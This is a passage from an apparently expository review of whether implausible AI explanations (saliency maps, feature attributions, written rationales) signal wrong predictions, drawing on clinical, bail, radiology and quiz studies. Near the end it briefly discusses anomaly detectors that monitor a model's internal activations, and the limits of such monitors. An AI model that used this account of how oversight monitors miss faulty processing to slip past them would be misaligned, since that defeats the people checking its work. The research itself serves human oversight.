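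If 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, the overseer from the previous section flags 50 wrong answers and 990 correct ones, for a precision of 4.8%. At that precision, an override by someone who is right 80% of the time would make the results worse, but the second review would still improve them slightly. The reviewers would examine 1,040 cases, repairing 25 answers and damaging about 20, for a net gain of about five correct answers. That may be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but probably not for product descriptions.

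### The older debate on overruling statistical predictions

Psychologists were arguing about when to overrule a formula long before AI explanations existed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared predictions from simple statistical formulas with clinicians' judgments and found that the formulas generally did as well or better. But he also described a case in which anyone would overrule the formula. It predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg.

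The broken leg easily meets the condition for an override. The formula had no information about the injury, which makes its prediction almost certainly wrong, and the person overriding it is almost certainly right. Few exceptions are this clear. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and that their changes introduce more errors than they correct, which means that (1 − p) × D was larger than p × R in the notation above.

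Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this problem among bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial, and recommended release or detention, but the judges often decided otherwise. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct regardless of skill. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how much misconduct would have occurred under the algorithm.

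On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random, and about 90% did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but they overrode it about as often as the rest and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so you couldn't have told from how often a judge overrode the algorithm whether the overrides helped.

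The more and less successful judges appeared to differ in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more successful judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the less successful ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence on the judges' reasoning suggestive. It fits Meehl's distinction between a fact that should change the prediction, such as a broken leg, and one that is vivid but irrelevant.

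The result was more encouraging for child-welfare workers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a hotline whose staff decide which reports of possible child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had made a risk-prediction tool show some incorrect scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Their overrides therefore distinguished wrong scores from right ones to some extent. This meets the minimum requirement in Jin and colleagues' second theorem, but it does not show that the workers' precision was above the break-even point.

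None of these older studies directly tested whether an odd explanation justifies an override. The clinicians had a formula's conclusion, the bail judges had a risk assessment and a recommendation, and the child-welfare workers had a risk score. They overrode the output because it conflicted with something they knew or believed about the case. The participants in Xu and colleagues' assisted condition did see written explanations, as did the law students who tested Worledge and colleagues' AI assistant.

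That assistant reviewed debt-collection cases against a list of legal requirements and explained each recommendation with quotations from the case files. In a controlled study of 66 law students, students who used the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often than those who didn't. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided. They were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that their overrides corrected more errors than they introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant.

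The quotations let the students check a reason against the documents before deciding, instead of relying on whether it sounded plausible. An explanation can expose a broken leg in the same way. In the earlier hiring example, a recruiter who sees the six years of management experience on the CV has found a relevant fact that the tool appears to have missed. She still has to decide whether that fact changes the ranking, but it is a better reason to override the tool than a feeling that the rationale was strange.

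## Whether odd attributions predict wrong predictions

An attribution gives a user less to check than a written reason, which a recruiter can compare with a CV. When the CT tool from the first section highlights a printed label in the corner of a scan, the radiologist can see that the label has nothing to do with bleeding, but the highlight doesn't show what the tool inferred from the label. How much she should distrust the prediction depends on how often such highlights accompany errors.

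### Calculating an attribution

For images, the usual attribution is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture in which warmer colours mark the parts that most influenced the prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, names Grad-CAM as one of the most common methods. It works backwards through a convolutional network, a type of image classifier whose last layers contain a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM proceeds in four steps:

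1. It takes the network's score for the predicted class, such as "bleed".
2. It calculates how much that score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly, and averages the results into one weight per grid.
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero.
4. It stretches the result to the size of the image.

Other methods change the image and record how the score changes. Occlusion covers one patch at a time. LIME divides the image into regions, hides many combinations of them, and fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the regions left visible. A region's weight in that formula is its attribution.

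For a table of numbers, such as a patient's test results, the attribution is a list of feature-importance scores. SHAP, a method from game theory, averages how much each feature adds to the prediction over the orders in which the model could receive the features. Suppose a model estimates a 10% risk of heart disease without knowing a patient's blood pressure or cholesterol, 20% with blood pressure alone, 25% with cholesterol alone, and 45% with both. Blood pressure adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its score is 15. Cholesterol adds 15 or 25, so its score is 20. The two scores add up to the full 35-point rise. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) notes that medicine already links both factors to heart disease, so these scores would look plausible to a doctor.

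### Scoring an attribution against a human annotation

To score a heatmap's plausibility by computer, researchers compare it with a region that an expert has outlined. Imagine a scan divided into 100 squares. A radiologist outlines a bleed that covers 12 of them, and the heatmap highlights 20, of which 9 lie inside her outline. There are three common scores:

- Intersection over union divides the shared squares by all the squares that either of them marked: 9 / (12 + 20 − 9) = 0.39.
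- The feature portion is the share of the highlight that falls inside the outline: 9 / 20 = 0.45. If some squares are brighter than others, they count for more.
- Pointing accuracy, or hit rate, considers only the brightest square. If that square is on the printed label, the map counts as a miss, despite the overlap elsewhere.

Whether a map looks odd can therefore depend on the score used. Intersection over union falls when a map leaves part of the bleed unmarked, but the feature portion does not. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model that drafts radiology reports, rejects overlap scores like intersection over union for attention maps, because a model can attend to the right anatomy without tracing the exact edge of a lesion.

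A score also needs a baseline. If the heatmap had highlighted 20 squares at random, 12% of the highlight would have fallen inside the outline on average. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) warns that this calculation is too simple for real maps, because they inherit a pattern from the network's internal grid even when they carry no information about the image. Researchers therefore have to measure the chance level by scoring random maps the same way.

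The same study compared two networks that estimate how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The rates at which their maps overlapped the heart's main pumping chamber differed by only 18%, but the chamber accounted for three times as much of one network's prediction as of the other's. The overlap score ranked the networks correctly but greatly understated the difference between them. This result concerns how faithfully the maps show what a network relies on, whereas an overseer needs to know whether the score is lower when the prediction is wrong.

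### Direct tests on medical images

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets five requirements for explanations in medical use. One of them, informative plausibility, is that explanations should look plausible when the AI is right and implausible when it is wrong. Jin, Li and colleagues then tested 16 heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and several versions of SHAP, on networks that classified brain tumours as high-grade or low-grade from MRI scans. They also tested twelve of the methods on networks that looked for tears in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

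An MRI examination contains several types of image, and some matter more to the diagnosis than others. The researchers calculated the feature portion for each type and weighted it by how much the network's accuracy depended on that type. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1 and correlated at 0.59 with physicians' ratings of the heatmaps. The physicians agreed poorly with one another, which limits how well any single score could match their ratings.

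For each method, a Mann–Whitney test then checked whether maps for correct predictions ranked higher in plausibility than maps for wrong ones, which is equivalent to testing whether the AUROC is above 0.5. On brain tumours, 6 of the 16 methods showed a significant difference. Occlusion had the largest, with a median plausibility of 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones. On knees, none of the 12 methods showed a significant difference.

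Part of the tumour result came from the mix of cases. High-grade tumours received more plausible maps than low-grade ones, whether the researchers sorted the cases by the network's answer or by the true grade. Among high-grade predictions, only occlusion and the closely related feature ablation still showed a difference between right and wrong answers, and no method showed one among low-grade predictions. Jin and colleagues concluded that no method met the requirement on either task, because even the best ones gave many right and wrong predictions the same scores.

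A warning sign can be useful without meeting that standard. The physician's flags in the first section also fell on many correct diagnoses, but flagged diagnoses still had triple the odds of error. Occlusion might have been useful on high-grade predictions, but the evidence is limited. Five networks read the same 74 scans and were right 89% of the time, which leaves about 39 wrong predictions in all.

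For all 16 methods, the plausibility of the tumour maps also rose with the probability that the network gave its prediction, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.60. The researchers suspect that heatmaps mostly reveal information already in the model, such as its confidence, which a doctor can read off the screen without the map.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this suspicion on a much larger scale in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design, on chest X-rays from one American institution. They then examined 303,768 decisions by each model at that institution and two other sites, one in the United States and one in Vietnam. Their plausibility score measured how strongly the attribution concentrated in the relevant part of the chest, adjusted for that part's size.

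Grad-CAM's maps pointed to the finding at most 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Adding the plausibility score to an error detector that used only the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUROC by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation between plausibility and correctness reversed from one hospital to another, so the detector calibrated at the first hospital performed worse at the second. An overseer who had learned to distrust odd maps at the first hospital could have flagged mainly correct predictions at the second.

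The study scored heatmaps by computer, and a radiologist may notice oddities that a concentration score misses. But the study is a stronger test of heatmaps as error detectors than the earlier work on tumours, because it is far larger, covers new hospitals and compares the maps with information the overseer already has.

### Choosing methods for their plausibility

Odd maps are weak evidence of a wrong prediction, but developers who choose the method that produces the fewest of them may get misleading maps more often. In an appendix to their critique of plausibility, Jin and colleagues reanalysed the tumour data, counting a map as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the network's probability for the correct answer by more than 0.75. Across the 16 methods, the share of misleading maps rose with average plausibility, with a Spearman correlation of 0.84.

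Some of this correlation follows from the definition. A map can't be misleading in this sense unless its plausibility is above 0.75, so a method that rarely scores that high will produce few misleading maps however badly the network performs. The result is still a useful warning about selecting methods for plausibility, because a method that highlighted the tumour on every scan would score highest and give no sign of any error.

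The appendix also contains a simulation of people working with an AI, with 1,000 trials of 2,000 cases each. Its results agree with the theorems in the previous section, but the researchers generated the plausibility scores themselves, so the simulation provides no evidence about real heatmaps.

### People looking for errors in heatmaps

Early experiments with people, which used older image classifiers, also had discouraging results. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers pictures that a classifier had mislabelled, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The workers saw the correct label, were told that the classifier had got it wrong, and had to pick its wrong label from five options. Some also saw five heatmaps made with three methods.

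In the first experiment, workers with heatmaps chose the right option 73% of the time and workers without them 81%, but the two groups saw different pictures and some people were in both groups. A second experiment showed both groups the same 200 new pictures and kept the workers separate. Heatmaps again lowered accuracy, from 73% to 63%. Accuracy fell most when the classifier had confused two similar-looking objects (66% with heatmaps, 84% without) or had inferred an object from its surroundings, such as a shower curtain from a bathroom (41% with heatmaps, 59% without). When the classifier had used only part of an object or chosen the wrong object in a crowded picture, workers with heatmaps did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

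The experiment tested whether a heatmap helps someone work out what the classifier mistook the picture for. It didn't test whether heatmaps help people detect errors, because these workers already knew that every label was wrong. The four false options were random ImageNet labels, so a worker could probably often succeed by choosing the option closest to the picture, and the heatmaps may have distracted from that.

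*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the overseer's task. It reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In some, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so participants had to rely on the explanation, and one set of studies used pictures of bird species that few non-experts could identify.

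Besides Grad-CAM, the studies covered three models with built-in explanations. BagNet scores small regions of the image separately, and its heatmap shows the scores that add up to the prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from training pictures and show the matches. In the next table, a flag means that a participant judged the prediction to be wrong. The last two columns use the formulas from the earlier sections, with an assumed base rate of 10%.

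| Explanation and pictures | Wrong predictions flagged | Correct predictions flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 32.8% | 27.6% | 1.2 | 12% |
| BagNet, birds | 42.4% | 24.4% | 1.7 | 16% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 46.4% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 16% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 37.2% | 34.0% | 1.1 | 11% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 44.8% | 29.2% | 1.5 | 15% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 35.6% | 34.0% | 1.0 | 10% |

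Participants accepted most of the wrong predictions in every study. Their flags were slightly informative in most cases, but by the previous section's standards, none would have justified an override unless the overseer was right on at least 84% of the flagged cases. Even a faithful explanation can fail to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones. BagNet's heatmap comes directly from the calculation behind the prediction, yet participants flagged right and wrong predictions on ImageNet pictures at nearly the same rate.

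In a harder task, participants saw four possible answers for one picture, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Comparing the maps for the different answers mostly led people to the model's answer.

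Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well its heatmap matched the object's location. This conflicts with the moderate correlation among the physicians who rated tumour maps. But the physicians knew where a tumour should be and rated the heatmaps directly, while the participants in the bird study were non-experts who rated their confidence in the prediction. An overlap score may be a fair substitute for an expert's sense of plausibility but a poor one for a lay person's.

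*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to HIVE's questions about models that match image patches. It argues that people are inconsistent when they rate vague qualities on a fine-grained numeric scale, and that HIVE hid the strength of each match, which these models use in their predictions. The ProtoPNet and ProtoTree rows may therefore understate how useful those explanations are. The objection about hidden match strengths does not apply to the heatmaps.

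### When the attribution method is at fault

A poor attribution method can produce an implausible map for a correct prediction. In the tumour study, the median plausibility of maps for correct predictions by the same networks on the same scans was 0.83 with one attribution method, DeepLift, and 0.04 with another, Grad-CAM. A doctor who flagged implausible maps would have flagged almost every correct prediction with Grad-CAM and very few with DeepLift.

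The choice of method also affects how plausible an explanation looks. *Evaluating Explainability* attributes the low plausibility of Eigen-CAM, a Grad-CAM variant, to the way it summarises the network's grids, which gives a broad picture of the whole image. Eigen-CAM doesn't use gradients for a particular class, so its map may look the same whichever answer the network gives.

Researchers can test a map by deleting the parts of the image it ranks most important and measuring how fast the network's performance falls. If it falls no faster than after random deletion, the map does not show what the network relied on. Jin and colleagues found that several methods did much better than random deletion on brain tumour images, but all the methods they tested on knee images did about as badly as random deletion. This may be why plausibility was unrelated to correctness on the knee images.

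In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a situation like the radiologist's printed label. They trained some networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on every image of a child before puberty. These networks learned to rely on the tag. Other networks did not, which the researchers confirmed by adding the tag to images and checking that the predictions rarely changed. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog photographs, and with two other cues, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

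When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it if the network relied on it, and often did so even when the network ignored it. Heatmaps from networks that ignored the tag scored between 0.41 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where random images score near 0 and identical ones score 1. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network had used it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed when a network relied on the blur.

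The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For classifiers that relied on a spurious cue, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with heatmaps. The median with heatmaps was still 3 when the researchers had warned participants about possible cues. The heatmaps made people more hesitant but didn't lead them to reject the faulty classifiers. The only group that rejected them, with a median of 2, had received the warning and seen scores for how strongly the classifier responded to named concepts, including the cue.

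*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some explanation methods may detect cues the user doesn't suspect. But both papers concern faults in a whole model. A network that learned to rely on a hospital's tag will often be right at that hospital, so finding the fault doesn't show whether a particular prediction is wrong.

Two methods may also highlight different places on the same image. The radiology review advises doctors against picking the map that matches their clinical intuition, since that only confirms what they already believed. It recommends consulting validation data, reporting the conflict to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and judging the case independently. Someone could also blank out the printed label and run the tool again. If the probability of a bleed stays the same, the highlight was probably misleading. If it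 falls sharply, the tool probably depended on the label, although altering the image may itself have lowered the probability. The radiologist would then still have to look for the bleed.

### The right place and the wrong conclusion

The Harrison.Rad report compares the mistakes of a newer model, which combines images with language, to those of human radiologists, who sometimes never look at an abnormality, sometimes look but don't notice it, and sometimes notice it but misinterpret it. On images of bones and joints, the model's attention more often fell outside the relevant area. On chest X-rays, its attention fell on the right area but its answer was still wrong, which the report likens to a misinterpretation. An odd heatmap might expose misplaced attention, but the heatmap for a misinterpretation would look plausible.

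*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) gives an example from a model that answers questions about photographs. The paper traces an answer to the training examples that influenced it most and to the visual concepts they share. In one wrong answer, the model attended to relevant parts of the picture but relied on the wrong concept. The paper compares only one correct and one incorrect answer here, so the example illustrates how such errors happen but not how common they are. It suggests that an overseer would need to know both which parts of a picture the model attended to and how it interpreted them.

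### Reading the model's internal activity

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model, whether or not the result seems odd to a person. Researchers record the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on cases they trust. A detector learns what is normal for those cases, such as each activation's average and how much it varies, and flags any new output whose activations are far from normal. If the CT tool usually recognises bleeds from brain tissue but relied on the label for one scan, the detector might flag that scan even if the heatmap looked fine.

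Such a flag means that the processing was unusual, but the diagnosis could still be correct, for example if the patient has a rare skull shape. If many of the trusted scans carried the label, the detector would treat relying on it as normal and would not flag it. The flag therefore needs the same test as any other.

The predictors described earlier that use a model's internal state had mixed success at telling right from wrong answers to the same question, even though they were trained on examples of both. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal cases, so its task is probably harder.

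Other tools use a second model to describe in words what the activations represent, such as "printed label from the emergency department". The overseer could then learn what the first model took from the region, which a heatmap doesn't show. But the second model can make mistakes, so a description may be strange even when the first model's processing is sound, just as a bad attribution method can produce a strange heatmap.

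In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already builds some of its working monitors on these tools, but that the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. If one of them indicated that the CT tool was using the label, the radiologist would have good reason to blank out the label and rerun the scan, but not yet to reject the diagnosis.

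## Whether odd written rationales predict wrong answers

Some problems with a written rationale are much better signs of a wrong answer than others. A written rationale makes claims in words, unlike a heatmap, so an overseer can compare them with the scan, the patient's notes or a CV. She may find that a claim is false or that the answer doesn't follow from the claims, or she may find no particular fault but still think the rationale reads strangely.

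### Checking claims against the source

The early evidence was encouraging. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested four language models: OPT from Meta, and GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002 from OpenAI. Each model saw a few worked examples with explanations, then answered new questions in the same style and explained each answer either before or after giving it. There were three tasks, with 250 test questions each:

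- Synthetic puzzles listed facts about people, such as that Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, and asked who hangs out with a student.
- HotpotQA questions require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers used an adversarial version, which adds misleading paragraphs.
- E-SNLI questions ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

An explanation counted as factual if it was true to the text supplied with the question, and as consistent if the answer followed from the explanation. A program applied both tests to the puzzles, while the researchers judged InstructGPT's HotpotQA explanations by hand. For E-SNLI they checked only consistency, because many explanations relied on common sense that the text could neither confirm nor refute.

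One HotpotQA question asked how many chapters a Japanese artist's most famous manga has. InstructGPT named the right series but said it had 64 chapters, a number the passage gave for a different title. The explanation reads well, and only someone who checked the passage would notice the error. Another question asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. InstructGPT correctly stated that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, then answered Atzerodt, an inconsistency that a reader can spot without the passage.

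When InstructGPT explained its HotpotQA answers before giving them, the explanation's factuality matched the answer's correctness 80.0% of the time. Always guessing "correct" would have been right 62.0% of the time, because that share of the answers was correct. The signal looks stronger in the underlying counts, where 48 of the 51 nonfactual explanations came with wrong answers. The next table treats each failed test as a flag for a wrong answer, and its last column assumes that 10% of answers are wrong.

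| InstructGPT's task and order | Reason for the flag | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, explanation first | Not factual | 48 of 95 | 3 of 155 | 26 | 74% |
| HotpotQA, explanation first | Not consistent | 19 of 95 | 3 of 155 | 10 | 53% |
| HotpotQA, answer first | Not factual | 68 of 115 | 9 of 135 | 8.9 | 50% |
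| HotpotQA, answer first | Not consistent | 39 of 115 | 6 of 135 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Puzzles, answer first | Not factual | 104 of 113 | 17 of 137 | 7.4 | 45% |
| Puzzles, answer first | Not consistent | 9 of 113 | 3 of 137 | 3.6 | 29% |

In the puzzles, true claims that support an answer prove it, so if a wrong answer follows from its explanation, the explanation must contain something false. When InstructGPT answered first, 95% of its explanations were consistent, meaning the answer followed from them, and checking their facts caught nearly every error. When it explained first, more than a third of the explanations were inconsistent. Some of these stated true facts that didn't support the answer, and whether an explanation was factual matched whether the answer was correct only 66.5% of the time.

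Consistency was almost useless for spotting wrong answers on E-SNLI. InstructGPT got 38% of the answers wrong, but 98.8% of its explanations were consistent, so checking for inconsistency could have caught at most 3 of the 95 errors.

The 94% precision on HotpotQA (48 of 51) would not carry over to most other settings, because Ye and Durrett deliberately included equal numbers of questions that GPT-3 had got right and wrong. If only 1% of answers were wrong, the same flag would have a precision of 21%. The 2% false-alarm rate is also based on only three answers. If it were really 4%, the 74% in the first row would fall to 58%.

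These results apply to someone who checks each claim against the passage, not to someone who only asks whether the explanation sounds right. The researchers warn that fluent explanations may lead users to believe wrong answers. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that a rationale can change how plausible an answer seems to both people and language models, an effect that a later section examines.

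### Using the check to correct answers

Ye and Durrett also used the signal to improve InstructGPT's answers. For each puzzle, a program went through the model's five most likely answers in order and chose the first one with a factual explanation. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. This method worked much better than the retries that Hegde measured, probably because a new answer replaced the old one only if it passed the check.

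A program couldn't judge factuality as simply on the other two tasks, so the researchers estimated it from shared words. For each sentence of a HotpotQA explanation, they found the paragraph that contained the largest share of the sentence's words. They used the lowest of these shares as the explanation's score. For example, if the best paragraph for one sentence contained 9 of its 10 words and the best paragraph for the other contained 6 of 10, the score was 0.6. They then used a simple formula to combine this score with the model's own probabilities, with weights fitted to a small set of questions with known answers.

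On E-SNLI, accuracy was 59.4% without adjustment and 65.4% after adjustment by a formula that used only the model's probabilities. Adding the explanation's score to the formula raised accuracy by about three more percentage points, to 68.5%. On HotpotQA, the formula changed which questions the model would answer if it could skip those it was least sure of. Average accuracy over all possible cutoffs rose from 64.4% to 68.8%.

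These gains are small compared with the gain on the puzzles, where the program could check the facts exactly. Ye and Durrett call word overlap a weak signal. The manga error, for example, would barely lower the overlap, because only the number in that sentence was wrong.

### Doctors checking medical rationales

In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) had physicians read 100 diagnostic rationales from GPT-4, a more capable model that OpenAI released in 2023. The physicians did not see the question, the correct answer or GPT-4's grade. They found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for correct ones.

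That gives a likelihood ratio of 3.6, close to the ratio of 3 for the invented physician in the first section. GPT-4 got between 22% and 28% of the study's exam questions wrong, depending on the prompt. At those rates, 50% to 58% of flagged answers would be wrong. Savage and colleagues conclude that a rationale is valuable for judging whether to trust an answer but offers no guarantee.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that studied tumour heatmaps, found more false alarms in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*. They put 207 multiple-choice questions from a medical journal's picture quiz to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The model answered 81.6% correctly, but nine physicians who had the official answers and explanations found flaws in 35.5% of the rationales for correct answers. That is about 60 flawed rationales,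 compared with only 38 wrong answers. Even if every wrong answer also had a flawed rationale, only 39% of the answers flagged for a flawed rationale would be wrong.

Many of the flaws didn't affect the diagnosis. Among its correct answers, the model misdescribed the image in 27.2%, made reasoning errors in 12.4% and made errors of medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but failed to recognise that two skin lesions, shown at different angles, had the same cause. This pattern isn't confined to older models, since Claude's misread ECGs in the first section also follow it.

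The number of false alarms probably also depends on how strict the judge is. *Unveiling GPT-4V's hidden challenges behind high accuracy on USMLE questions* tested the same kind of model on the US medical licensing exam. It describes the model's explanations for correct answers as high quality, but also reports invented details and misinterpretations.

### What predicted correct answers in a quiz tournament

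Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, compared many properties of a rationale at once. They organised quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of each game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

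The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation. A program calculated 49 of them, such as length, readability and the number of words shared with the question. The language model GPT-4o rated the other eight on a scale from 1 to 5. For each feature, they fitted one formula that used only that feature to predict whether the AI's answer was correct, and another to predict which of two explanations the players would choose.

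The best predictor of correctness was GPT-4o's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, with 76% accuracy. Its rating of whether the explanation cited specific clues as evidence reached 74%, and its rating of how logically the reasoning led from the clues to the answer reached 72%. Features that predicted the players' choices included the presence of quotation marks (70% accuracy), similarity in meaning to the question (66%), and word overlap (63%), but all three were weak signs of a correct answer. Citing evidence was the only feature among the best predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

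These percentages have different baselines. Always guessing that the AI was correct would be right about 59.4% of the time. Question understanding improves on that by about 17 percentage points and coherence by about 13. The players chose between two explanations, so random guessing would predict their choice 50% of the time, and quotation marks improve on that by 20 points. Quotation marks therefore predicted the players' choices better than coherence predicted correctness, even though 70% is less than 72%.

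An accuracy of 76% doesn't determine the likelihood ratio, because it combines both kinds of error. If low ratings for question understanding flagged 20% of correct answers, they must have flagged about 70% of wrong ones, for a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Applied to a model that is wrong only 5% of the time, that flag would classify just under 80% of answers correctly, while always guessing "correct" would be right 95% of the time. But the flag would still raise the probability that an answer is wrong from 5% to about 16%.

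GPT-4o may also have been able to answer some of the quiz questions correctly, in which case its ratings partly reflect its own answers. An overseer who doesn't know the answer might rate question understanding less accurately. Gor and colleagues add that an AI may write better explanations for easier questions, which is the difficulty problem described in the second section. They also chose questions designed to be hard for both people and AI.

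The players rarely relied on explanations to settle a disagreement. In 682 cases where a team revised its answer and had a real choice to make, the players relied on explanations in about 30 (4.4%), on agreement between the two agents in 55%, and on their own knowledge in 34%. When they relied on explanations, they ended up with the right answer 83% of the time. In one of these cases, one agent confirmed the team's answer with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct, because they preferred its explanation, which cited the text of the question.

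### Coherent rationales for wrong answers

A model can also write a coherent rationale by reasoning carefully from a mistaken starting point. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, created such mistakes by adding a passage to each of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. The passage, typically about 37 words long, looked relevant but changed neither the correct answer nor the method. Thirty-eight models attempted each problem five times with the passage and five times without it, both with and without a request for an explanation.

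A separate model, Grok 4.3, graded the responses with access to the verified answer and a full worked solution. When an explanation was requested, it gave the response four yes-or-no marks: whether the final answer was correct, whether the response contained an explanation, whether the answer followed from the reasoning (coherence), and whether the reasoning matched the worked solution. A second model regraded a sample and agreed with 97.6% of the verdicts on the final answer.

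| Share of responses | Without the passage | With the passage | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% | −13.1 |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% | −0.8 |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% | −1.3 |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% | −12.0 |

For every 100 responses, the passage produced about 13 more wrong answers but only one more incoherent response, and the increase in incoherent responses was not statistically significant. An overseer who checked only for coherence would miss nearly all of the additional errors. The comparison with the worked solution tracked these errors closely, but anyone who has the worked solution already knows the answer. Models that reason at length by default lost about as much accuracy as those that don't.

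The averages don't show whether incoherent responses were wrong more often than coherent ones. They might well have been, since InstructGPT's inconsistent explanations usually came with wrong answers. The experiment also had no human readers, and an economist might have noticed that a rationale relied on an irrelevant passage. Akimitsu concludes that detection has to rely on something outside the response, such as an independent solution.

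This seems to conflict with the quiz tournament, where coherence was one of the better predictors. But Gor and colleagues measured how well the reasoning led from the question's clues to the answer, so a rationale that left out an important clue could get a low rating. Akimitsu asked only whether the answer followed from the model's written reasoning, a standard that a model can easily meet even when it misunderstands the problem.

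### Plausible rationales and the model's other answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures how often the expectations readers form from a model's explanation match its answers to related questions, not whether odd explanations predict wrong answers. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The measure is called simulation precision. Language models wrote follow-up questions for each explanation. People, or GPT-4 on one of the two tasks, then inferred how the original model would answer them, and the researchers compared these predictions with its actual answers.

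The predictions were right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. In one failure, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

People also rated how plausible the explanations were, based on their factual correctness and logic. Across four explanations of the same question, these ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.02 with simulation precision. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.38, which is too much agreement for noise in the ratings alone to explain the near-zero result. A more plausible rationale is therefore not necessarily a better guide to how the model will answer related questions.

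The finding doesn't show that plausibility is unrelated to error, because simulation precision measures whether the model's other answers fit its rationale, not whether the original answer is right. GPT-4's answer about the bacon sandwich was correct according to the dataset, even though its rationale led readers to a wrong prediction. If a model wrongly says that bears can use chopsticks because omnivores can, a reader may still correctly predict that it will say the same of pigs. Simulation precision was also lower on the yes-or-no questions (79.8%) than on a task that involved choosing the more helpful of two replies (89.0%), although the models were right more often on the yes-or-no questions (75.9% versus 66.7%).

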